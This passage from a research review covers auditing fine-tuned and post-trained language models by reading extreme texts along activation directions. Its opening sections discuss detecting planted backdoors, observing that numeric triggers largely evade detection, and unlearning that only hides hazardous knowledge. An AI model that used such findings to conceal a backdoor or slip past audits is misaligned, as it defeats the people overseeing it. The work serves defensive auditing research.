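The sign of the direction matters here too. Replacing a and b with −a and −b leaves (a·z)b unchanged, so the sign of either vector on its own is arbitrary. The 69% figure uses the sign whose texts named the trigger more often, which an auditor wouldn't know in advance. The rate across both signs was 35%, which implies that the other sign produced almost no correct texts. An auditor would read 16 texts for each sign, and on average about 11 in one list would name the thematic trigger, which should be easy to notice.

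The method clearly failed on numeric triggers. The backdoors distinguished the codes very reliably, so the model has the information needed to recognise each one, but none of the generated texts contained the right code. Corpus search found a few, but at a rate of 5%, a list of 16 passages would contain the code less than once on average, and a reader would have no reason to pick it out. This matters for security because someone hiding a backdoor could easily choose an arbitrary code instead of a theme.

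The 21% for numeric backdoors is also low, although their payloads were words, not numbers. The payload for code 864 included "sleeping beauty" and "enchanted kingdom". So the type of payload doesn't explain why the generator found it less often.

The team also tried reading payloads from activations. They subtracted the original model's activation at the trigger from the backdoored model's and averaged the result over eight prompts. At two later layers, the generator named 73% of thematic payloads from this difference, and about a fifth of those with numeric triggers. This requires prompts that contain the trigger, so it is useful only to someone who already knows the trigger.

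Even the thematic results come from an unusually easy case. Each adapter consists of two vectors at a known place in the model, so the team knew which directions to interpret. Full fine-tuning can change every weight matrix, so researchers have to decide which of many directions matter.

### Comparing models neuron by neuron

Neurons are a ready-made set of directions for such comparisons, because every neuron in a fine-tuned model has a counterpart in the base model. Shone and Dunlap compared these counterparts for models with planted backdoors, models with emergent misalignment, and models that had learned a trait from seemingly unrelated data, like the one that learned to prefer cats from numbers. They identified neurons responsible for the trained behaviours and built auditing methods that find such behaviours from the model's weights. The neurons helped an auditor discover behaviours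 that the fine-tuning had hidden.

Shone and Dunlap also found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. This makes extreme texts more useful, because a description based on the base model's top passages should still largely apply after fine-tuning. The misaligned persona features fit this pattern, since they existed before the models were trained on bad advice. In their companion work on how neurons function, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when they move it to most other layers.

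However, the auditor's success can't be credited to top passages alone, because Shone and Dunlap combined them with other evidence when choosing neurons and also compared weights, which doesn't involve ranking texts. The experiment supports using top passages as one source of evidence among several, but it doesn't show how much they contribute.

Shone and Dunlap applied the same comparison to unlearning, which is fine-tuning meant to make a model forget something. They examined public versions of models that researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and some worked through mechanisms resembling a backdoor. This is close to the case of changed use, because if the information is still there and only how it reaches the output has changed, a ranking of texts along a cybersecurity direction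 could look much the same before and after unlearning.

Other auditing methods describe activations directly, without ranking texts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave their natural language autoencoders to agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model. These agents outperformed the baselines and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. Comparing such methods fairly requires many planted behaviours. AuditBench, published on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* in March 2026, provides 56 models with hidden behaviours for this purpose.

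### From narrow fine-tunes to broad post-training

Minder and colleagues warn against treating narrow fine-tunes as stand-ins for broader training, and their results support this. They found little or no readable trace when they applied their tools to ordinary chat tuning. Adapting models to a particular domain, which is broader training than teaching them a few false facts, left traces that were weaker but still partly readable.

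They also compared fine-tuned chat models with the base models from before any chat training, so the difference included all of post-training as well as the planted false facts. In the two models they tested, the agent identified the false facts about as well as before. A small amount of narrow training at the end evidently had a much clearer effect on these activations than all the chat training before it.

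A simple calculation suggests why broad training might be harder to interpret. Suppose the training data covers 100 subjects equally, and each subject shifts activations by a vector of length 1, at right angles to all the others. The average of these shifts has a length of only 0.1, and its cosine similarity with each of them is also 0.1, so no subject would stand out in the average. If the data covered only one subject, the average would be that subject's vector, with length 1. Real training is more complicated, but mixing ordinary text into the false-fact documents weakened the traces, much as this calculation would suggest.

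These results are stronger evidence against reading average differences than against reading extreme texts. Post-training teaches a model to treat different inputs differently, such as refusing some requests and answering others. An average over the opening tokens of random web pages could easily miss such uneven changes. Ranking texts by their change in score might find them, but Minder and colleagues didn't try this, and the experiment on bad medical advice also used only averages.

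The persona features are a more encouraging precedent because they helped explain why a narrow set of training data changed the models' behaviour on many subjects. But the researchers measured the shift on the medical questions they had used for fine-tuning. Someone studying a released assistant usually doesn't have its training data and wouldn't know which prompts to choose.

Researchers could make planted fine-tunes a harder and more realistic test by mixing in unrelated data. Minder and colleagues recommend adding as much as possible, provided the model still learns the planted content. Researchers could then check whether ranking texts by their change in score finds content that the average difference no longer reveals.

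## What extreme texts show about the post-training of released models

Researchers can't check a method on a released assistant the way they can on a model where they planted a known change through fine-tuning, because post-training changes many things at once and nobody has a full list. They can still compare checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training. Most such comparisons use average scores or steering, while researchers have used extreme texts mainly to work out what a direction means.

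Checkpoints are hard to compare because a direction from the post-trained model may mean something slightly different in the base model. The prompts may also be formatted differently for each checkpoint, which alone can make the scores differ.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues studied how a model's default assistant relates to the other characters it can play. They had three post-trained models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as "gamer" or "oracle", with five sets of instructions per role. They used a judge model to discard answers that didn't fit the role, then averaged the activations over the rest to get a vector for each role. The Assistant Axis is the average activation for a model's default answers minus the average of the vectors for the roles it fully played.

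To interpret this direction, the team ranked roles instead of texts. They began with the first principal component of the role vectors, which is close to the axis. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end, and bards, ghosts and leviathans were at the other. The ranking was much the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The default assistant was almost at the end of this component, but well inside the range of roles on each of the next nine components.

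The far end of the axis is an average over hundreds of characters, so it has no single meaning. When the team steered the models far from the assistant, Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, poetic prose, which fits the bards and ghosts among those characters. Qwen often invented a human past. In one case, when prompted to act as an economist, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

The team also examined which of 15,000 user messages from simulated conversations led to the highest- and lowest-scoring replies. Requests for checklists, technical explanations, edits and practical advice kept the models near the assistant end of the axis. Replies scored lowest after messages that pressed a model to reflect on its own nature or describe its experience, asked it to write in a particular voice, or disclosed emotional distress. This is the part of the study closest to reading extreme texts. It shows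 what moves a post-trained model along the axis, but not what post-training changed, because it included no base models.

Two other experiments did involve base models. In one, the base version of Gemma processed role-played answers that the post-trained version had generated. The team computed the principal components of each version's activations separately on this same text, and the two sets were nearly identical. This is good evidence that the base model already distinguishes these characters in much the same way.

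In the other, the team computed the axis in the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the activations of the base versions. Base models aren't trained to take turns in a conversation, so the team had them continue openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". With steering towards the assistant end, more of the speakers in the continuations were therapists and consultants, and far fewer had a religious or spiritual purpose. The speakers also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful.

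Lu and colleagues conclude from a steering experiment that the axis is mainly inherited from helpful human characters in the base model, and that post-training added other associations, such as being an AI. This is plausible, but default and role-played answers also differ in style, and steering towards plain professional prose might by itself produce more consultants and fewer mystics. The experiment also doesn't measure how far post-training moved the models along the axis, which would require scoring the base and post-trained models on the same text.

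### Emotion scores before and after post-training

Sofroniew and colleagues did make that kind of measurement with their emotion vectors. They took the vectors from the post-trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 and applied them unchanged to the base model. They gave both versions the same prompts in the same format, some neutral and some emotionally charged. They measured the activations' cosine similarity with each vector at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply, and compared the averages. The results for a selection of the 171 emotions, rounded to three decimals, show the pattern.

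| Emotion | Base | Post-trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooding | −0.014 | 0.027 | +0.040 |
| Gloomy | 0.002 | 0.033 | +0.031 |
| Serene | 0.019 | 0.041 | +0.022 |
| Empathetic | 0.035 | 0.050 | +0.015 |
| Happy | 0.011 | −0.006 | −0.018 |
| Enthusiastic | 0.006 | −0.021 | −0.027 |
| Playful | −0.002 | −0.030 | −0.028 |
| Spiteful | −0.006 | −0.036 | −0.030 |

Quiet, inward emotions, most of them sad, rose the most, and outwardly expressive ones, both pleasant and hostile, fell the most. Sofroniew and colleagues describe this as a shift towards less pleasant and less intense emotions. The fall in intensity is clearer, since the pleasant emotions "serene", "thankful" and "peaceful" also rose and the unpleasant emotions "spiteful" and "vindictive" fell.

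Comparing only each model's highest-scoring emotions would have missed most of this, because "empathetic" and "sympathetic" ranked first and second in both models. "Brooding" rose more than any other emotion but still ranked only 19th afterwards.

Post-training produced large changes on several prompts. When a user had cut off friends and family in favour of the assistant, "listless" and "sullen" rose while "smug" and "delighted" fell. When a user called the model basically perfect, "brooding" and "gloomy" rose while "jubilant" and "ecstatic" fell. When a user asked how the model felt about Anthropic withdrawing it from service, "vulnerable" rose while "cheerful" and "self-confident" fell. The replies changed in a similar way. In response to the praise, the base model's reply used the word "flattered", whereas the post-trained model's reply described the praise as a little uncomfortable.

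Most of the change from post-training wasn't specific to emotionally charged prompts, although these examples suggest that the model learned particular reactions to flattery or loneliness. Across the emotions, the changes on charged prompts had a correlation of 0.90 with the changes on neutral questions, but the changes on charged prompts were somewhat larger. Much of the fall in "jubilant" after praise might therefore also appear after a question about geography. Subtracting the average change on neutral questions would show how much of the fall is specific to praise.

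A shift this uniform could also partly reflect the token where the team measured it, the colon after "Assistant". Post-training changes this colon from punctuation in a transcript to the point where the model's own reply begins. The change in scores was larger in later layers, which fits the team's view that scores there reflect the tone of the planned reply.

The emotion vectors also did not reflect an important change in preferences. The team repeated their preference test on the base model, and its choices among the 64 activities were similar to the post-trained model's except on misaligned and unsafe ones. "Be free from human oversight and monitoring" was in the upper half of the base model's preferences and near the bottom of the post-trained model's. Yet the activity's "hostile" score was 0.012 before post-training and 0.011 after, and its "blissful" score fell by 0.006, about as much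 as for many harmless activities, so something other than these two scores must account for the change in preference.

### One partisan direction in two Llama models

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam compared the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B along the partisan direction from the Instruct model. Each model received 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Abortion access in America should be" and "The best way to cook a steak is". Tam scored one activation per prompt at layer 18, with positive scores on the Republican side.

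| | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest score | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Mean | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.070 |

The base model's extreme prompts look sensible. "The Heritage Foundation promotes" scored highest and "The ACLU fights for" scored lowest. The base model continued each sentence from the organisation's point of view, while the Instruct model described both organisations from the outside and listed their positions. Tam argues that post-training compressed the partisan signal.

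The sensible extremes are weaker evidence than they seem. Tam warns against reading the base model's scores as partisan, because the direction came from the Instruct model. The scale also looks different, since the base model's score of 1.253 for one prompt is about twelve standard deviations above the Instruct model's average for Republican tweets. Without that prompt, the base model's standard deviation would be about 0.20, still nearly three times that of the Instruct model.

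A larger doubt is whether the Instruct model received the sentences as plain text or as user messages in its chat format. Its answers often restart the sentence, as a reply to a user would, instead of continuing it. In chat format, every prompt ends with the same few tokens, which mark the start of the assistant's turn. If Tam took the activations at those tokens, the shared ending alone would make them more alike and bring the scores closer together along almost any direction.

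This could also explain why the Instruct model used so few SAE features. Across all 84 prompts, 706 different features were active in the base model and 244 in the Instruct model. The five features with recognisable political content were sometimes active in the base model and never in the Instruct model. Giving both models the same plain text, and also scoring them along random directions, would show how much of the compression is specific to politics.

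Reading extreme texts did help prevent one mistake. The Instruct model's average score of 0.169 could suggest a slight Republican lean, although its answers were balanced. Tam traced about two thirds of this score to a constant that reflects the average congressional tweet. Most of what the active features added came from feature 32143, whose top tweets share numbered points and cited statistics. Instruct models often write in this format, and Republicans used it more than Democrats in the tweets, so much of the rest of the score reflects format rather than political lean.

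Tam concludes from steering experiments that post-training disconnected partisanship from the output. Tam added the same vectors to the base and Instruct models on 12 prompts. With a feature for attacks on the Biden administration, the base model generated text calling federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the Instruct model still generated descriptions of what they are designed to do. The scores moved by the same amount in both models, which Tam takes as a sign that the internal representation still responds. But adding a vector d to an activation changes its score on a direction v by v·d in any model, even an untrained one, so the equal change is not evidence about either model.

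The difference in the text is evidence that the Instruct model is harder to steer. Tam calls this "severing", which is too strong, because in an earlier paper Tam made the same Instruct model write partisan text by steering along the full direction. It is also uncertain how much of this structure the base model shares, since Tam didn't train a probe on its activations.

### Why both checkpoints need the same prompt

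A false result in *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) shows how much the format can matter. Laubrock compared six open base models with their post-trained versions on judging whether a German text was written by a person or an AI, a task with known answers. For some of the models, Laubrock also computed a difference-of-means direction from human to AI texts at the last token of the prompt, and steered along it to see how the answer changed.

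In an early comparison of the base and fine-tuned versions of OLMo 3, a difference in prompt format made fine-tuning appear to reverse the direction's effect. The base model received a plain prompt, and the fine-tuned model received the same question in its chat format. Pushing the fine-tuned model towards "AI" lowered its log-odds of answering "AI" by 0.27. When both models received the plain prompt, the same push raised the fine-tuned model's log-odds by 0.09, an effect no larger than that of random directions. The base model didn't respond clearly either.

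The models' ordinary answers also depended on the prompt format. Laubrock scored them with d′, which is 0 for guessing and negative when a model ranks the texts the wrong way round. A d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.76. On summaries of textbook chapters, the base version of OLMo 3 had a d′ of 0.01. The final version had a d′ of −0.32 in chat format and 0.39 with the plain prompt, so post-training appeared to harm performance in chat format and improve it with the plain prompt. The plain-prompt figure is uncertain because the model assigned only about 30% of its probability to the two permitted answers.

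Using a plain prompt for both the base and post-trained models shows what training changed, but perhaps not how the assistant behaves in use, because people don't normally use an assistant that way. It is therefore best to test the post-trained model in both the plain and chat formats, and to attribute to training only the difference from the base model on identical text.

With identical plain prompts, post-training made the answers worse in 14 of 18 comparisons, and the average change in d′ was −0.34. The wording of the prompt affected individual results considerably, but the average across three different prompts was similar, at −0.29.

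The models' activations still contained the information needed to answer, but their answers made little use of it. Probes on the activations reached a median d′ of 1.35 on short chat messages, 2.66 on newspaper articles and 3.70 on the textbook summaries. Classifiers that only counted words did about as well, so the information was mostly about vocabulary and style.

### Which directions carry over

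Applying one direction to two checkpoints assumes that it means the same thing in both. Laubrock checked this by training probes on one checkpoint and testing them on the other. On activations from the text being judged, the probes' average d′ fell by at most 0.15 at any depth. At the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, it fell by between 0.7 and 1.9 in the upper third of the network. Many of the probes on the text were almost perfect to begin with, which makes a loss harder to detect, but the losses were also small on the chat messages, where the probes started out less accurate.

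A direction may therefore carry over well for ordinary text and much less well just before a reply. This supports using one direction for a corpus search in both models, but it is a reason for caution about the emotion comparison, which measured scores at the colon before the reply. Laubrock's models are far smaller than Claude and the task was different, so the problem may differ in size. However, Sofroniew and colleagues found that steering the base model with the same vectors changed its preferences in the expected way. Across emotions, the effect of steering had a correlation of 0.87 with the effect predicted from the scores, compared with 0.85 in the post-trained model. This supports their assumption that the vectors kept their meaning.

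Whether a base model's direction still works after post-training can also depend on the property. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, built directions for truthfulness and for refusal in base and post-trained models. The truthfulness directions were very similar, and the base model's direction also worked for steering the post-trained model. The refusal directions differed, and the base model's direction had only limited effect on the post-trained model. The truthfulness direction may have carried over better because a model can learn about truth from ordinary text, while refusing requests is largely a behavior of assistants.

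Laubrock also exchanged activations between checkpoints to find where post-training had its effect. Apertus, an open model with 32 layers, judged the textbook summaries worse after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The table gives d′ after an exchange at layer 16.

| Activations exchanged | Base model, given fine-tuned activations | Fine-tuned model, given base activations |
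|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | −0.04 |
| Tokens of the text | 0.43 | −0.11 |
| Tokens after the text | −0.42 | 0.41 |

Swapping the activations for the text between the base and fine-tuned models made almost no difference, but swapping those for the question and answer cue after it restored the fine-tuned model's judgement and ruined the base model's. The combined models can behave unlike either original, as the −0.42 shows, but the contrast between the rows is clear. OLMo 2, the other model in this test, gave the same result. In the lower layers of Apertus, the activations for the text also carried part of the change.

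Here, fine-tuning changed how the model uses the direction, so ranking the texts by their scores at layer 16 could give nearly the same list before and after fine-tuning.

A ranking would have revealed the change in another of Laubrock's tests. For each checkpoint, Laubrock trained a truth probe on that checkpoint's own activations for simple statements such as "The city of Bokaro is in India", then applied it to negated ones such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China".

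| Model | Probe, base | Probe, fine-tuned | Answers, base | Answers, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −1.43 | 3.05 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −1.28 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 3.36 |

In the base models, the probe's score apparently depended on whether the city and country belong together, regardless of the word "not". False statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in India" therefore tended to score as true. After fine-tuning, the probe generally ranked true negated statements above false ones, almost perfectly so in Apertus. The highest-scoring negated statements would have been mostly false before fine-tuning and mostly true after it.

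A probe trained directly on negated statements separated true from false perfectly in both base models, so they did not necessarily lack the information. Fine-tuning changed what the simple truth direction captured and how the models answered. The extreme texts could have exposed the change in what the direction captured, but only if the collection included negated statements and the researcher ranked them separately.

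### Reading the training data and retraining

Researchers who have a model's training data can rank that data instead of a general corpus. Sofroniew and colleagues scored transcripts from Claude's reinforcement learning on some of their emotion vectors and read the highest-scoring ones. Most contained emotional text that the task called for, such as role-play, or that was already in the prompt. In others, the "angry" vector was active when the model refused a request to design features that exploit children, and the "panicked" vector was active when software stopped responding or a document's totals didn't add up.

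These transcripts show when the vectors were active during training, but not whether any transcript changed the model. The model may have reacted the same way before training, or learned the reaction from thousands of less striking examples further down the list.

Laubrock faced the same limit when looking for the cause of the changed judgements. A search of OLMo 2's 939,344 fine-tuning conversations found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, and none to judge whether an AI wrote a text. These counts fit the idea that models improve at what they practise, since fine-tuning had improved the models' answers about negated statements and worsened those about authorship. But many other things in the data could also have taught a model to read negations carefully.

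Retraining can test such an explanation. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, either alone or with about 2,000 added judgements of news texts whose labels were either correct or random. Each d′ below is an average over three training runs.

| Test texts | Nothing added | Random labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| New texts from the same news sources | −0.30 | 0.13 | 4.28 |
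| Local newspaper articles | −0.06 | −0.06 | 2.18 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 0.03 | 1.39 |
| Short chat messages | 0.04 | −0.21 | −0.58 |

Training on correct labels improved the model's judgements of news and textbooks, but training on random labels for the same kind of texts did very little. The correct labels also made the model worse at judging chat messages. A probe for AI-written news in the base model helps to explain this, because it also ranked the chat messages the wrong way round. Across 300 messages, the probe's scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, and of 0.04 with those of the models trained on random labels. The base model's probe direction thus predicted which chat messages the models trained on correct labels would misjudge.

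The experiment shows that a small set of examples can change how a model uses what it represents. It doesn't identify what caused the decline in the released OLMo 2, because fine-tuning on the 20,000 ordinary conversations didn't reproduce that decline.

To find the cause of a behaviour in a released model, researchers need to change the model's training data. In 2026, researchers at Goodfire ranked post-training examples along a probe for an unwanted behaviour, removed or relabelled the top 30,000, and retrained the model. Either change made the behaviour less common.

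Retraining a model without the top-scoring examples gives stronger evidence that they cause a behaviour than reading them does. An example can score high because it shares a topic or style with the behaviour, and a reader can't tell whether the model would have behaved differently without it. Retraining tests this for the removed examples as a group, but not for any single one. It also needs a control in which researchers remove 30,000 random examples, because a smaller training set could weaken the behaviour by itself.
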